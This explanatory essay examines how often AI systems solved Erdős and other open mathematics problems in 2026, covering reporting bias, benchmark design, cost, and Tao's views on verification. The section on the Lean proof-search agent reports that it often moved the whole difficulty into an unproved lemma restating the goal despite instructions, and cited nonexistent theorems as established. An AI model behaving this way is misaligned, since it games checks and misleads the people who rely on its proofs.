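The mathematician Paata Ivanisvili had the idea for the database, and he and Mehmet Mars Seven put it online as *Problem Hunting with LLMs*. It covers Erdős problems and questions from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for professional mathematicians. GPT-5.2 Pro made most of the early attempts. Anyone can contribute, but only with output from the most advanced models.

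Each attempt carries one of nine review labels. It starts as "unreviewed", or as "flagged" if somebody wants others to look at it. Reviewers can then label it "incorrect", "partial", "plausible" or "accepted", and "accepted" requires a citation. The other three labels mark answers that may be correct but do not settle an open question. "Technicality" means the answer fits the wording but not the intended problem, "trivial" means it follows at once from known remarks or standard results, and "known" means it reproduces an existing result.

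Aristotle's proof of the easier version of problem 124 would count as a technicality, and GPT-5.2's answer to problem 333 would count as known. Problem 281 is harder to classify. On 17 January, "accepted" would have been the obvious label for a verified proof, but after KoishiChan's discovery a strict reviewer could have argued for "trivial".

The database also has a "solved" status, which means only that the model claimed to have a solution. Counting those entries would give a much higher success rate than Tao's, so he presumably went by the reviews. The database includes failures, but it is not a controlled experiment, because contributors choose which problems to try and don't have to submit every failure.

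### Why failures go missing

Tao called the lack of reported failures, which the wiki also warns about, a reporting bias. He said that people whose AI tools make no progress on a problem have little reason to say so, and that reports of failure spread less on social media than reports of success.

Suppose twenty people each try a model on 30 different open problems, and it solves 1% of the 600. If they announce only the six successes, readers don't see the 594 failures. If twenty more people join them the next month, the number of announcements doubles even though the model is no better. This may partly explain the rush of solutions in early January 2026, when many more people were trying Erdős problems than a few months before.

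The bias also affects cost estimates. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news on how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had failed on nine problems for each one it solved, the cost per solution would be up to $20,000.

Feng and colleagues, who published their failures prominently on Tao's advice, made a similar point about time. People who argue that AI accelerates mathematics tend to cite tasks it finished faster than a person would have. They leave out the hours mathematicians spend reading wrong answers, repairing subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

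### Google DeepMind's run on 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng's team ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. An agent is a program that lets a language model work through a task in many steps. Google DeepMind built Aletheia on its model Gemini Deep Think and included a verifier that assesses whether each answer is likely to be correct.

The verifier let through 212 answers. Human graders, most of them not experts in the relevant areas, narrowed these to 27 for specialists to examine. The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200 answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant. For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a published solution. For another three, it had worked out a solution that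 turned out to exist already. The remaining five results appeared to be new, but only two of them settled a whole problem.

So the same run supports very different percentages:

| Answers counted | Number | Share of 200 graded | Share of 700 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 2.5% | 0.7% |
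| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Only the right-hand column is comparable with Tao's figures, because the 200 graded answers had already passed a filter. Tao's "percentage point or two" fits the 13 meaningful answers well but is somewhat high for the new results.

The run may also have missed some solutions. Nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and the team accepted that its first round of human grading might be noisy. Problems 281 and 728 were open at the time, so Aletheia must have tried them, but neither is among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both the next month. Together, the available tools can therefore solve a larger share of the problems than any one of them can alone.

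The team's experts judged that none of the five new results would have made a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This agrees with Tao's remark about the easy end of the spectrum.

### Nine Lean statements out of 353

In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team published a test in which Lean checked the proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that start from a Lean file containing a theorem and a placeholder for its proof. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The most elaborate agent also keeps a collection of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks them so that new attempts can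 build on the promising ones, and an older system, AlphaProof, tries to fill the remaining gaps.

The team ran this agent on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems then available in Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures, allowing up to 3,000 rounds of work on each. The agent proved nine, or 2.5%. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

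The nine statements belong to only seven problems, because two problems each contributed two parts, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. For problem 138, for example, the agent had proved a variant, but the main question remained open. Dividing four by 353 would not give the success rate per problem, because the 353 also include parts and variants.

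Tsoukalas and colleagues report that running the agent on a problem it solved cost a few hundred dollars, and they acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable was also a significant expense. If every search had cost $300, the whole set would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement proved. The real figure was probably higher, because failed searches ran to the limit while successful ones stopped early.

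The team later tried a much simpler agent, with no ranking and no AlphaProof, on the nine statements. It proved all of them, but at greater cost on the hardest. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to better language models and to the feedback from Lean. Versions with smaller models proved none. The team tested the simple agent only on statements that the elaborate one had already proved, so we can't tell how it would have done on the other 344.

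In their sample of failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even when instructed not to. In other cases it relied on nonexistent theorems that it described as established in the literature. Lean rejects such proofs automatically, whereas in the test by Feng and colleagues, a person had to find the errors that the verifier missed.

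### Tao's list of shortcomings

Tao returned to the quality of the evidence in his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. In the essay based on it, Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, wrote that there were by now a great many data points on what AI could do in mathematics, but that most had not come from controlled conditions. He described these shortcomings:

- People announce successes and not failures, and have incentives that are not scientific.
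- They often don't disclose the number of attempts or the computing power they used.
- They often don't disclose how much human scaffolding there was, meaning the help that people gave the model or built around it.
- It is often unclear how far earlier literature had contaminated the problem, so that the model could draw on an existing answer.
- People sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they would like it to be.

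The evidence on problem 281 holds up fairly well against this list. Somani's public transcript shows the human help and the working time, but it cannot show how many other problems he had tried. The older route also makes contamination a concern.

Tao mentioned First Proof as a better kind of evidence. In this project, mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online. Expert referees judged proofs from four AI systems for the second batch of ten problems. The systems used models that were public on 28 May 2026. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

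The 70% and 1–2% success rates come from tests that differ in almost every respect. Every First Proof problem had a known, short solution, so none was impossibly hard, and a problem counted as solved if any of the four systems solved it. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, warns against placing such results on a single scale. It argues that a benchmark score and a solution to an open problem are different achievements, and that a collection of notable cases doesn't provide a success rate for the field.

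### FrontierMath Erdős

Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős partly in response to Tao's list of shortcomings. They added to the list that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems. Their benchmark fixes the problems, the software and the budget in advance, and they report every result.

Bloom had previously criticised the use of his website to measure AI progress, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and in how much work people have put into them. For the benchmark, he chose the problems he considered hardest and most interesting among the 652 still open. He included only those whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. This left 68 conjectures from 65 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimated that AI had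 solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. It must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, and a separate program checks that the model has not altered the statement or assumed the answer.

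A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The other four models tested solved none. They were two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1.

The budget determined whether at least one result counted. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI measured its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's actual prices turned out to be about twice as high, which gave it nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this afterwards by discarding a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Counting it would have made the score three of 68, or 4.4%.

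Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores too. If a model's correct argument rests on a theorem missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove that theorem as well. Epoch AI gives an extreme case from outside the benchmark, an 18-page AI solution of problem 90 whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of problem 281 was in ordinary prose, so under these rules it would have counted as a failure until somebody formalised it.

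Contamination is harder to exclude than the other shortcomings. Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems so that a model could not simply repeat a published solution. But problem 281 also had no published solution, as far as anyone knows, and it still turned out to follow from older theorems. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some of their 68 problems may have surprisingly simple solutions too.

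### How much two out of 68 can tell us

The 3% is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes in 68 cases. Its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) with *p* = 2/68 and *n* = 68, is about 2 percentage points. The commonly used range of two standard errors in each direction would extend below zero.

An exact calculation avoids this by finding the true rates at which the result would be surprising. At a true rate of 0.36%, a model would solve two or more of 68 problems only 2.5% of the time, and at 10.2% it would solve two or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%. The same method gives about 1.2% to 4.8% for the nine of 353 in the Lean test. A score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the benchmark scores alone are only weak evidence that Astra is better than any one of the other models.

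These intervals also assume that the problems are independent draws from a larger set, but Bloom picked them by hand, and some are related. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea could conceivably solve several of those. Another three are possible answers to a single question.

Repeated attempts give better evidence that Astra's two successes were not luck. Epoch AI ran the same model again with larger budgets and varying software. Across all attempts, including the benchmark run, it solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. It also solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. In total, it solved five of the 68 conjectures, or 7%, at a cost of over $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed.

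The single-attempt success rate understates what the model can do on problems like 548, but a few more attempts made no difference on most of the others.

### After September

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. This time the company also disclosed how many problems it had given the model, about 4,000. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported the same figure. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released 722 papers, which fell into 372 groups of results.

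Counting each group as one problem gives a rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 234 of 4,000, or 6%. The paper contrasts the overall rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

The release still falls short on some of Tao's other points. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, and 42% of all the proofs came with a complete check in Lean. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost of a result at $100 to $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, including them raises the estimate to about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

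| Test | Attempted | What counted as success | Limit or typical effort | System and date | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 700 open problems | New answer to the intended question, judged by people | One answer each | Aletheia, December 2025 | 5 (0.7%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 Lean statements | Lean proof | 3,000 rounds | Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, published May 2026 | 9 (2.5%) |
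| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 selected conjectures | Lean proof or disproof | $300 and 72 hours | GPT-6 Astra, published September 2026 | 2 (3%) |
| Leech and colleagues, on OpenAI's release | About 4,000 problems | Published result, full or partial | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing | Unreleased OpenAI model, October 2026 | 372 (9.3%) |

The percentages in the last column, from 0.7% to 9.3%, don't show a curve of progress because the sets of problems differed in difficulty. The 3% on FrontierMath Erdős is probably the most impressive of the first three, because Bloom had left out the obscure problems that supplied most of the earlier successes. Astra would presumably have solved a larger share of all 652 open problems than of the 68 that Bloom considered hardest.

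The set of open problems also changes as AI systems solve the easy ones. If a tool could solve 2% of the problems open in January, and people used it to do so, its success rate on the rest would be close to zero. A later tool would have to be better to solve 2% of what remained.

GPT-5.2 Pro was not among the five models in Epoch AI's test, but it would probably have done no better than the later GPT-5.5, which scored zero. The test's 68 conjectures also give the clearest sign of how quickly Tao's January figures went out of date. All 68 were open in August, and by 29 October 17 of them (25%) had solutions, many from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). However, that percentage combines the work of everyone who tried, with or without AI and at any cost.

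### Why the rate does not carry over to all of mathematics

Tao's figures were about Erdős problems, and success rates can differ on other collections. Tsoukalas and colleagues also ran their agent on 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It proved 44 of them, or 8.9%, three and a half times its rate on the Erdős statements. Many of those conjectures may have been easier or less studied.

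The rate could just as well be lower in other parts of mathematics. Erdős worked mostly on number theory and combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as graphs, and many of his questions need few definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues found their agents did best where Lean's library is mature and a task can be split into manageable pieces. They thought problems requiring extensive new theory were further out of reach than most Erdős problems.

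Erdős problems are also already formulated. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. None of the tests in the table measures the ability to find such statements, because each gave the AI a question that somebody had already written.

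## Harder problems solved later in 2026

In his January posts, Tao wrote that the Erdős problems solved by AI were overwhelmingly near the easy end of the difficulty range, and that he did not think the median problem was within AI's reach. The evidence supported this view for about three months. In April, AI systems began to solve problems that specialists had worked on for years without success.

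### The lull in February and March

Around February, Tao posted that the run of AI solutions had paused because the easiest problems had already been solved. According to an OpenAI summary, he and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, discussed on 4 March how AI could help with the long tail of obscure problems. In *Terence Tao* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast episode of 20 March, host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the pause had continued.

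Tao thought that AI had stopped solving Erdős problems entirely by itself, and "not for lack of trying". Most of the solutions it found alone had come within a single month. AI had by then helped to solve about 50 of the problems, and some 600 remained. Tao knew of three separate attempts to run the best models on every open problem. They had produced minor observations and a few older solutions from the literature, but no new solution by AI alone.

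Tao compared the problems to cliffs in a mountain range at night. Some are three feet high and some a mile, and nobody can see which is which. He likened the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They had cleared the lowest cliffs, but the rest were too high. The machines either cleared a cliff or fell back, whereas a mathematician who gets halfway up can mark the place and start again from there.

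Tao described this as a contrast between breadth and depth. Models were good at trying every standard technique on a problem, often with fewer mistakes than people make. But he said that in a typical paper in a top journal, existing methods handle perhaps 80% of the problem and the author has to invent something for the rest, which he had not seen a model do. Almost all of the 50 solved problems had practically no literature, because Erdős had mentioned them once or twice and nobody had published an attempt.

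In the interview, he also predicted that the next big advance in the models would lead to solutions to a few more problems, and that sooner or later an AI might get lucky and solve a prestigious one through a shortcut everyone had missed.

### Problem 1196

The first problem to break the pattern was solved a few weeks later. A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is called primitive if no member divides another. The prime numbers and {2, 5, 9, 21} are both primitive sets. Erdős gave each such set a score, the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all its members *a*. The primes have a score of about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a higher score, and Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this in 2022.

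Problem 1196 concerns the case where all the members are larger than some number *x*. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured in the 1960s that the highest possible score falls to 1 as *x* grows. It can't fall any lower, because the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors have a score close to 1 when *k* is large. Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture but got no further than a bound of about 1.4, in 2023.

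Liam Price, who knew none of this, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt on an idle Monday afternoon in April and received what looked like a correct solution, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, who realised that it was special and alerted experts. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Barreto also had the proof formalised in Lean, using software from the company Math, Inc. The proof shows that the score exceeds 1 by at most a constant divided by log *x*.

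According to heise, the central idea is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position. Each step divides the current whole number *n* by one of its prime-power factors. A factor *q* that is a power of the prime *p* is chosen with probability log *p*/log *n*. These probabilities add up to 1 because the logarithms of the prime factors of *n*, counted with repetition, add up to log *n*. For example, the process moves from 12 to 6 or to 3 with a probability of about 28% each, and to 4 with a probability of about 44%.

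Every number on such a path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of passing through the different members therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the process passes through each number *a* above *x* with probability very close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which is that number's contribution to the score. The score is therefore at most 1, apart from an error that shrinks like 1/log *x*.

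Combinatorialists use the same kind of argument to prove the LYM inequality, which concerns families of sets in which no set contains another. Number theorists have long known the formula for log *n*, which is presumably the one Scientific American described as well known in related areas but never before applied to this problem. Tao told Castelvecchi that the link to probability was only implicit in the model's text. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao then shortened the proof.

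Tao said that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They all began with the same standard moves, which transferred the question to a continuous setting. He wrote on the forum that the AI runs consistently stayed with whole numbers. Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that players had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Tao thought the problem may have been easier than expected and that specialists had a kind of mental block.

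This resembles his account of problem 281, where he suspected that the people who had looked at the problem didn't have the right tools for it. But for 281 he was guessing, from the lack of follow-up work, that the wrong specialists had looked. The right specialists had looked at 1196, and Lichtman's published bound shows how far their approach took them. The proofs also differ, because GPT-5.2 Pro solved 281 by moving from the whole numbers to a larger system with a measure on it, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 1196 by staying within the whole numbers. A general preference for one kind of mathematics therefore can't explain both successes. A simpler explanation is that the models are less likely than specialists to start with the customary first step in a field.

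Nobody has found an older way to solve problem 1196. Unlike almost all of the 50 problems Tao described in March, it had a serious literature. A single prompt was enough to solve it, only weeks after Tao said that such solutions had stopped. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting". Tao said the solution had revealed a new way to think about large numbers and how they are built from primes, but that its long-term significance was still unclear. He also repeated his warning about unreported failures.

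### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

A row of *n* points, one unit apart, gives *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2*n*. Finer grids give more. If the spacing is 1/5, every point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That makes about 6*n* pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives each such point 16 neighbours at distance 1, or about 8*n* pairs. By refining the grid as *n* grows, Erdős could exceed any fixed multiple of *n*, but the number of pairs still grew more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power of *n* above the first. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

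OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds *n* raised to some fixed exponent greater than 1, for arbitrarily large *n*. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the construction uses number fields, which are number systems made by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the fractions. Erdős's grid comes from one of the simplest, made by adding the square root of −1. The new construction also needs a Golod–Shafarevich argument, a 1960s method for showing that certain towers of ever larger number fields never end.

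Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so most had presumably tried to prove it rather than look for a counterexample. The case is a little like 1196 in that respect, but the model's construction was much further from anything people had tried, and mathematicians considered the problem far more important. In a companion paper, nine mathematicians explained the proof and commented on it. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called it "an intimidating construction". Tim Gowers of Cambridge and the Collège de France wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". He added that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to that standard.

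Within weeks, other mathematicians had substantially improved the result, as Quanta Magazine reports. Four of them, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős. He conjectured that adding and multiplying the members of a finite set of numbers in pairs must produce either many different sums or many different products. Their counterexample uses real numbers, and the question for whole numbers remains open. This reuse is perhaps the best evidence of the proof's value, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how hard the problem was.

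Liu reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos independently found a slightly weaker disproof a few days later. That makes it less likely that OpenAI's result was a lucky run, although neither success shows how many other problems the companies had tried.

### From July to November

The later results came quickly, and most were unrelated to Erdős. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when one can undo a transformation given by polynomials. Liu notes that experts care mostly about the two-dimensional case, which is still open.

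On 1 August OpenAI published ten advances by its model Astra, three of which settled Erdős problems. All ten came with proofs in Lean. One showed that non-sofic groups exist. These are, roughly, systems of symmetries that rearrangements of finitely many objects cannot approximate. Researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Such contamination would be harder to detect than the old theorem behind problem 281.

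OpenAI then released 722 papers on 6 October. About half were unverified at the time, according to Liu, and within days the company withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof, with a Lean version, on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, in every dimension. People had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

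The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had proved it with Claude, along with a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), and the Lean community certified it within a day (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

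Tao had discussed this problem with Patel in March. He doubted that a fully autonomous, one-shot attempt was the right approach, but he could imagine "smart humans assisted by extremely powerful AI tools" solving it. Alpöge and Claude fit that description, though Claude may have done a larger share of the work than Tao had in mind. Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Tao also expected that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. It is too early to tell whether this proof contains either, because nobody yet understands it.

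### The easy end and the median problem

Tao's statement that AI solutions clustered among the easier problems fairly described the tools of January 2026. The problems those tools had solved had received little attention from specialists, had been unclear until recently, or had answers that followed from older theorems. None of this is true of the unit distance problem, so the statement was out of date by 20 May at the latest.

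On 14 January, Tao thought that harder problems still needed people to plan the overall strategy. That also proved untrue of problem 1196, because Price contributed no strategy to the proof and did not know what the problem was. The link Tao saw then between more autonomy and easier solutions has therefore weakened, at least as a guide to which problems AI can solve alone.

Tao's 7 January comment on problem 728, that AI was applying existing methods to Erdős problems, fits these later results better. The proof of 1196 relies on a standard formula, and the unit distance counterexample relies on established theory from another branch of mathematics. In both cases the new part was seeing that the method applied. Tao had said in March that a lot of published mathematics consists of trying known methods on new problems. He did not know how far that alone could go, but it has evidently gone further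 than he expected.

The remark about the median problem is harder to judge. Subtracting the solved problems from the totals gives these counts for Bloom's website:

| Date in 2026 | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | 483 | 696 |
| Early August | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October | 576 | 645 |

The number of solved problems rose by 93 in almost nine months. Even if all 93 had been open in January and AI had solved them all, they would be only 13% of the 696. To reach the median, AI would have to solve about half.

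But the website's total probably lags behind the number of problems actually solved. It rose by only 11 between early August and 17 October, although the models were far stronger than in spring. Yet by 29 October there were solutions to 17 of the 68 hard conjectures that Bloom had picked for Epoch AI's benchmark, all of them open in August. Somebody has to check a solution before Bloom changes a problem's label, and fewer people may be willing to check them. Tao has stepped away from the Erdős problem community to get his own work done. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore".

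So AI models solved some hard problems while problems of average difficulty remained open. AI companies had good reason to aim at famous conjectures, and current models may be able to solve obscure problems of average difficulty that no one has properly tried them on. To find out, someone would have to run the strongest models on all 645 remaining problems and publish the failures.

Tao no longer describes the limits of AI as he did in January. In a post of 8 September, he wrote that there were now "no clear frontiers" between problems that AI can and can't solve. He blamed the speed of change and AI companies that did not disclose their negative results.

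In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) wrote that AI could now solve many problems previously thought difficult, and that the person prompting it increasingly needed no special expertise. He added that most problems at the current frontier of mathematics remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". This remark loosely resembles the January one about the median, but it refers to the frontier of all mathematics rather than to a list of Erdős's questions.

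### More proofs than readers

Tao's main concern had meanwhile moved from what AI can solve to what happens to the solutions. In a post after the proof of 1196 and the release of GPT-5.5, he wrote that mathematics was passing from "an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". The wiki's list of claimed solutions not yet assessed had grown from one or two at a time to nearly twenty.

Tao developed the point in his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, where he argued that a solved problem has to pass through five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has greatly accelerated the first stage and, through Lean, often the second. The later stages depend on people who are mostly volunteers. On Bloom's website, some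 people who submitted AI proofs had said they were not qualified to check them.

Tao thinks better writing by AI would help only up to a point. People writing up a proof tend to reveal the difficult parts, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows to slow down. AI polishing can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Current models also often explain trivialities at length and the new idea too briefly. In January he had been more enthusiastic about how quickly AI could write and rewrite an account of problem 728. The two views are compatible, because several people had worked through those drafts, and there would be little time to do that for hundreds of papers at once.

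OpenAI's October release tested the system severely. In *This is normal bad work*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Huiberts (2026) accused the company of omitting proper attribution and splitting 372 results into 719 files. She argued that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation of which steps are new and which are known. In another guest post, *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite the papers, which can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. Volunteers had earlier done similar rewriting on a smaller scale for problem 728.

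The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so this one hardly deserves the name. That seems to confuse truth with understanding. The Lean check settles whether the hypothesis is true, and number theorists can now rely on it, though they still lack the understanding they had hoped to gain along the way.

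In March, Patel had asked Tao about almost exactly this situation, and Tao was not very worried. He said that once a Lean proof exists, people can take it apart, study each lemma separately, remove what is unnecessary and have other AIs look for more elegant versions. He had seen this work on Bloom's site and mentioned a 3,000-line proof. The Riemann proof is more than 5,000 times as long, so it will test whether the method still works at that size.

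In a blog post of 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results made public with heavy use of AI from most to least "digested". A theorem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, ranked first because it had a proof that people can read as well as a Lean version. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, ranked second. The generalised Riemann hypothesis, by far the most famous of the three, ranked last.

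### The supply of good problems

In September Tao wrote that AI was using up good open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them. This worry would have sounded odd in January, when over 600 Erdős problems were open and AI could solve one or two percent of them. He compared the situation to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. People can invent endless new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but hardly any would teach mathematicians something, because they are too easy, impossible, or unconnected to other questions.

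Researchers find good problems largely by working on other ones. They try something, see where it fails, and learn which question to ask next. Tao wrote in a post on 10 September that an AI aimed straight at the solution skips this slow and playful part. People then get the answer without the lessons, insights, collaborations and new problems that the work would have produced. Five days earlier, he had proposed that AI companies compete to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight instead of a solution.

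The loss is not inevitable, since the AI's proof in the unit distance problem led people to new results within days. It helped that the proof was short enough for nine mathematicians to explain and used methods from a theory others already knew.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used an AI model to search 32,944 mathematics papers posted online between 1 March and 20 August for statements about AI use. The share in which the authors disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Those papers named open problems 717 times, and in 510 cases the authors described the problem as fully resolved. This 71% is not a success rate, because people mostly write papers about problems they have made progress on, and nobody has independently checked the claims. The count does suggest that several named open problems a day were being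 solved by the summer, even before OpenAI's October release.

Tao was also concerned about secrecy. On 8 September he wrote that a mere rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians would then have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves, which would reverse centuries of open science. In a dispute over such a case that month, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working with Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gone after a result on the Navier–Stokes equations once it knew of the method the two were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American.
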